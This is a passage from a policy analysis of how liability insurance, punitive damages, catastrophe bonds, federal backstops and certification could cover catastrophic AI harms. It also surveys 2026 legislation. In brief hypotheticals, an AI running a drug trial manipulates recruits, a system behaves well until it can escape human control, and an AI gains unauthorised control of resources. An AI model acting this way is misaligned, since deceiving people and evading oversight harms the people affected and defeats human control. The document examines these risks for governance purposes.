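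The power to refuse cover would matter more than the price, provided that the insurer asked for the right safeguards. Under the narrow mandate, an insurer that collects $120 million from a developer could spend $10 million examining it, an advantage that cyber insurers lacked. Trout has not answered one part of Schwarcz and Wolff's objection, that the insurer may not know what to look for, although engineers on loan from the developers to a mutual insurer would help.

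### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages for small accidents that reveal the danger of an uninsurable disaster. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot recruit enough people honestly and manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The damages would cover their injuries and also the much larger harm that a system willing to deceive people might have done.

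The method depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and the developer pays a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost for each, damages can reflect a disaster of up to $20 trillion, more than the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. With only ten near misses, the limit falls to $200 billion. Weil accepts that his remedy fails when near misses are rare, and in that case he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

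The greatest dangers may come with the fewest warnings. Weil himself describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. A near miss also leads to liability only if it injures somebody who sues. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a kind of warning, but nobody lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If the trial patients won $5 million in compensation, a court might add $45 million in punitive damages, far less than the $16 billion that is a thousandth of a $16 trillion disaster.

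Punitive damages are also hard to combine with compulsory insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose many authors include Weil, notes that limiting or barring them would make AI liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether this would benefit the public.

### Selling the risk to investors

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose raising money outside the insurance industry through catastrophe bonds, which reinsurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer sets up a separate company, investors put money into it, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happens before the bond ends, the money goes towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because investors have paid in advance, nobody has to collect from a bankrupt firm.

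Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want another four to six times that amount, for a total fee of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would hold $350 million to $500 million, or $70 million to $100 million for each developer, which does not exceed the limit in Trout's broad mandate. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

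They would also tie each developer's fee to an independent index of its safety. But even if the whole difference between a 10% and a 14% fee depended on safety, the lowest-rated developer would pay only $4 million a year more than the highest-rated on $100 million of bonds, which is about what Anthropic earns in an hour.

The hardest part of using bonds is defining a disaster in the contract. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a set amount of resources, would be quick, but the bond might pay when there was no disaster or fail to pay when there was one. Paying when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold avoids arguments about blame but makes careful developers share the cost of careless ones. Bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, and *Underwriting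 the Agent Economy* concludes that they cannot replace setting standards and checking customers.

### A federal promise to pay

Trout argues that if the federal government would step in after an AI disaster anyway, promising explicitly to do so at least lets it ask for something in return. The government could charge developers for the promise and require security measures. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, which no private tester could produce. A government backstop can easily omit the upfront charge, as the terrorism programme does.

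That programme's annual exercise is worth copying even without the promise. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and makes insurers estimate what they would pay. One scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of over $240 billion. More than 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the same exercise for AI. An AI version would make insurers think about dangers they had missed, though some would probably respond by writing new exclusions.

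### Insurers in place of hired certifiers

Other proposals rely on private certifiers. The government would set safety goals and license independent organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers would usually choose and pay their own certifier. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks this would repeat a mistake made before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks took their securities to whichever credit-rating agency would rate them favourably. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurer do the checking, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the resulting claims.

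He argues that the example of Underwriters Laboratories, where manufacturers pay for the tests, does not carry over to advanced AI. Lamp buyers look for the label because they do not want the lamp to burn their own house down. Much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who are not customers, so buyers will not demand safety on their behalf.

His other example is weaker. To show that insurers protect people who aren't their customers, he cites the pedestrian-safety ratings from the crash-test institute that car insurers fund. The institute began those ratings only in 2019, although car insurers had already been paying for injured pedestrians for years.

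Weil concedes that the worst disasters would hardly affect the premium, because they would bankrupt the insurer too, so it has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He also argues that largely the same precautions prevent ordinary losses and catastrophes, such as containing models during tests and protecting them from theft. This is partly true. In factories, sprinklers saved both goods and lives, but wider stairs saved only lives. A filter that stops an AI model from explaining how to make a pathogen may be a similar case, since it does little to prevent everyday claims.

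### What lawmakers had done by late 2026

No American law appears to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had stalled, while modest bills close to companies' existing practices had become law.

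Proposals for certification have advanced further than proposals for insurance. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed certifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five certifiers, and Virginia is studying the idea. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed. Weil says Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to link it to insurance.

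The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the law has not settled whether a developer or its customer is responsible when an AI agent does harm. In October Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, published a draft that would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

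Two other proposals define catastrophe almost identically but for opposite purposes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would make developers strictly liable if a model killed 100 people or did $1 billion of property damage. Its summary does not mention compulsory insurance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that OpenAI backed, would free developers from liability for harm on a similar scale if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety plans. An insurer would then owe almost nothing after a catastrophe, however high the policy limit, which is the problem Weil and Arnold raised about liability shields.

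### Two harms that test every proposal

The table sets the proposals against the steps between a harm and an insurer's payment.

| Proposal | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate with a mutual | Exclusions, and low limits up to about $2 billion | Damage above the limit, and harms that nobody can trace or claim for |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | The victim's need to prove carelessness or a defect | A developer that cannot pay |
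| Punitive damages for near misses | Damage too large to pay, by charging for the risk early | Near misses that nobody notices or sues over |
| Catastrophe bonds | The risk that nobody can pay, up to the money in the bond; sometimes the wait for a court | Larger damage, and disasters outside the definition |
| Federal backstop | Damage above the private limit | Every earlier step; less care if developers do not pay for the promise |
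| Insurers in place of certifiers | The inspector's wish to please the developer | Disasters larger than the insurer's capital |

If an AI system caused a disaster so great that no court was sitting and no company was left to pay, nobody could claim, and the insurer would lose less than in a $2 billion accident. A precaution that prevented only this disaster would therefore be worth nothing to the insurer. Bonds and a federal backstop have the same defect because they also pay afterwards. Of the proposals in the table, only punitive damages would charge developers for the risk of this disaster before it happens, and they need a near miss first. The others would help only where a precaution against smaller accidents also prevented the largest one. The Senate draft would let the government block a model before its release, a power that does not depend on anyone being able to pay.

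The second harm is gradual. Suppose chatbots fill public debate with false claims, and voters come to distrust accurate news as well. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI's part in misinformation or election interference, although he doubts that these risks are large. Every proposal in the table fails here, because there is no claimant, no date of loss and usually no single developer to blame. A compensation fund financed by a flat charge on developers would not give them a reason to reduce the risk either, since careful and careless developers would pay the same.

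Certifiers have an advantage over insurers in this case because a government could tell them to check whether a model gives voters false information about how to vote, even if no voter could win damages for it. An insurer has no financial reason to run that test. Weil is right that a certifier whom the developer pays may be lenient, but the government could choose the certifier and charge the developer.

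Even then, one government's power would be limited. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts AI harms by how complex they are and how long they take to unfold. Private insurance suits simple harms that happen quickly. Slow, complicated harms that cross borders are the hardest to deal with, because a model developed under one country's rules can affect public life in many others.
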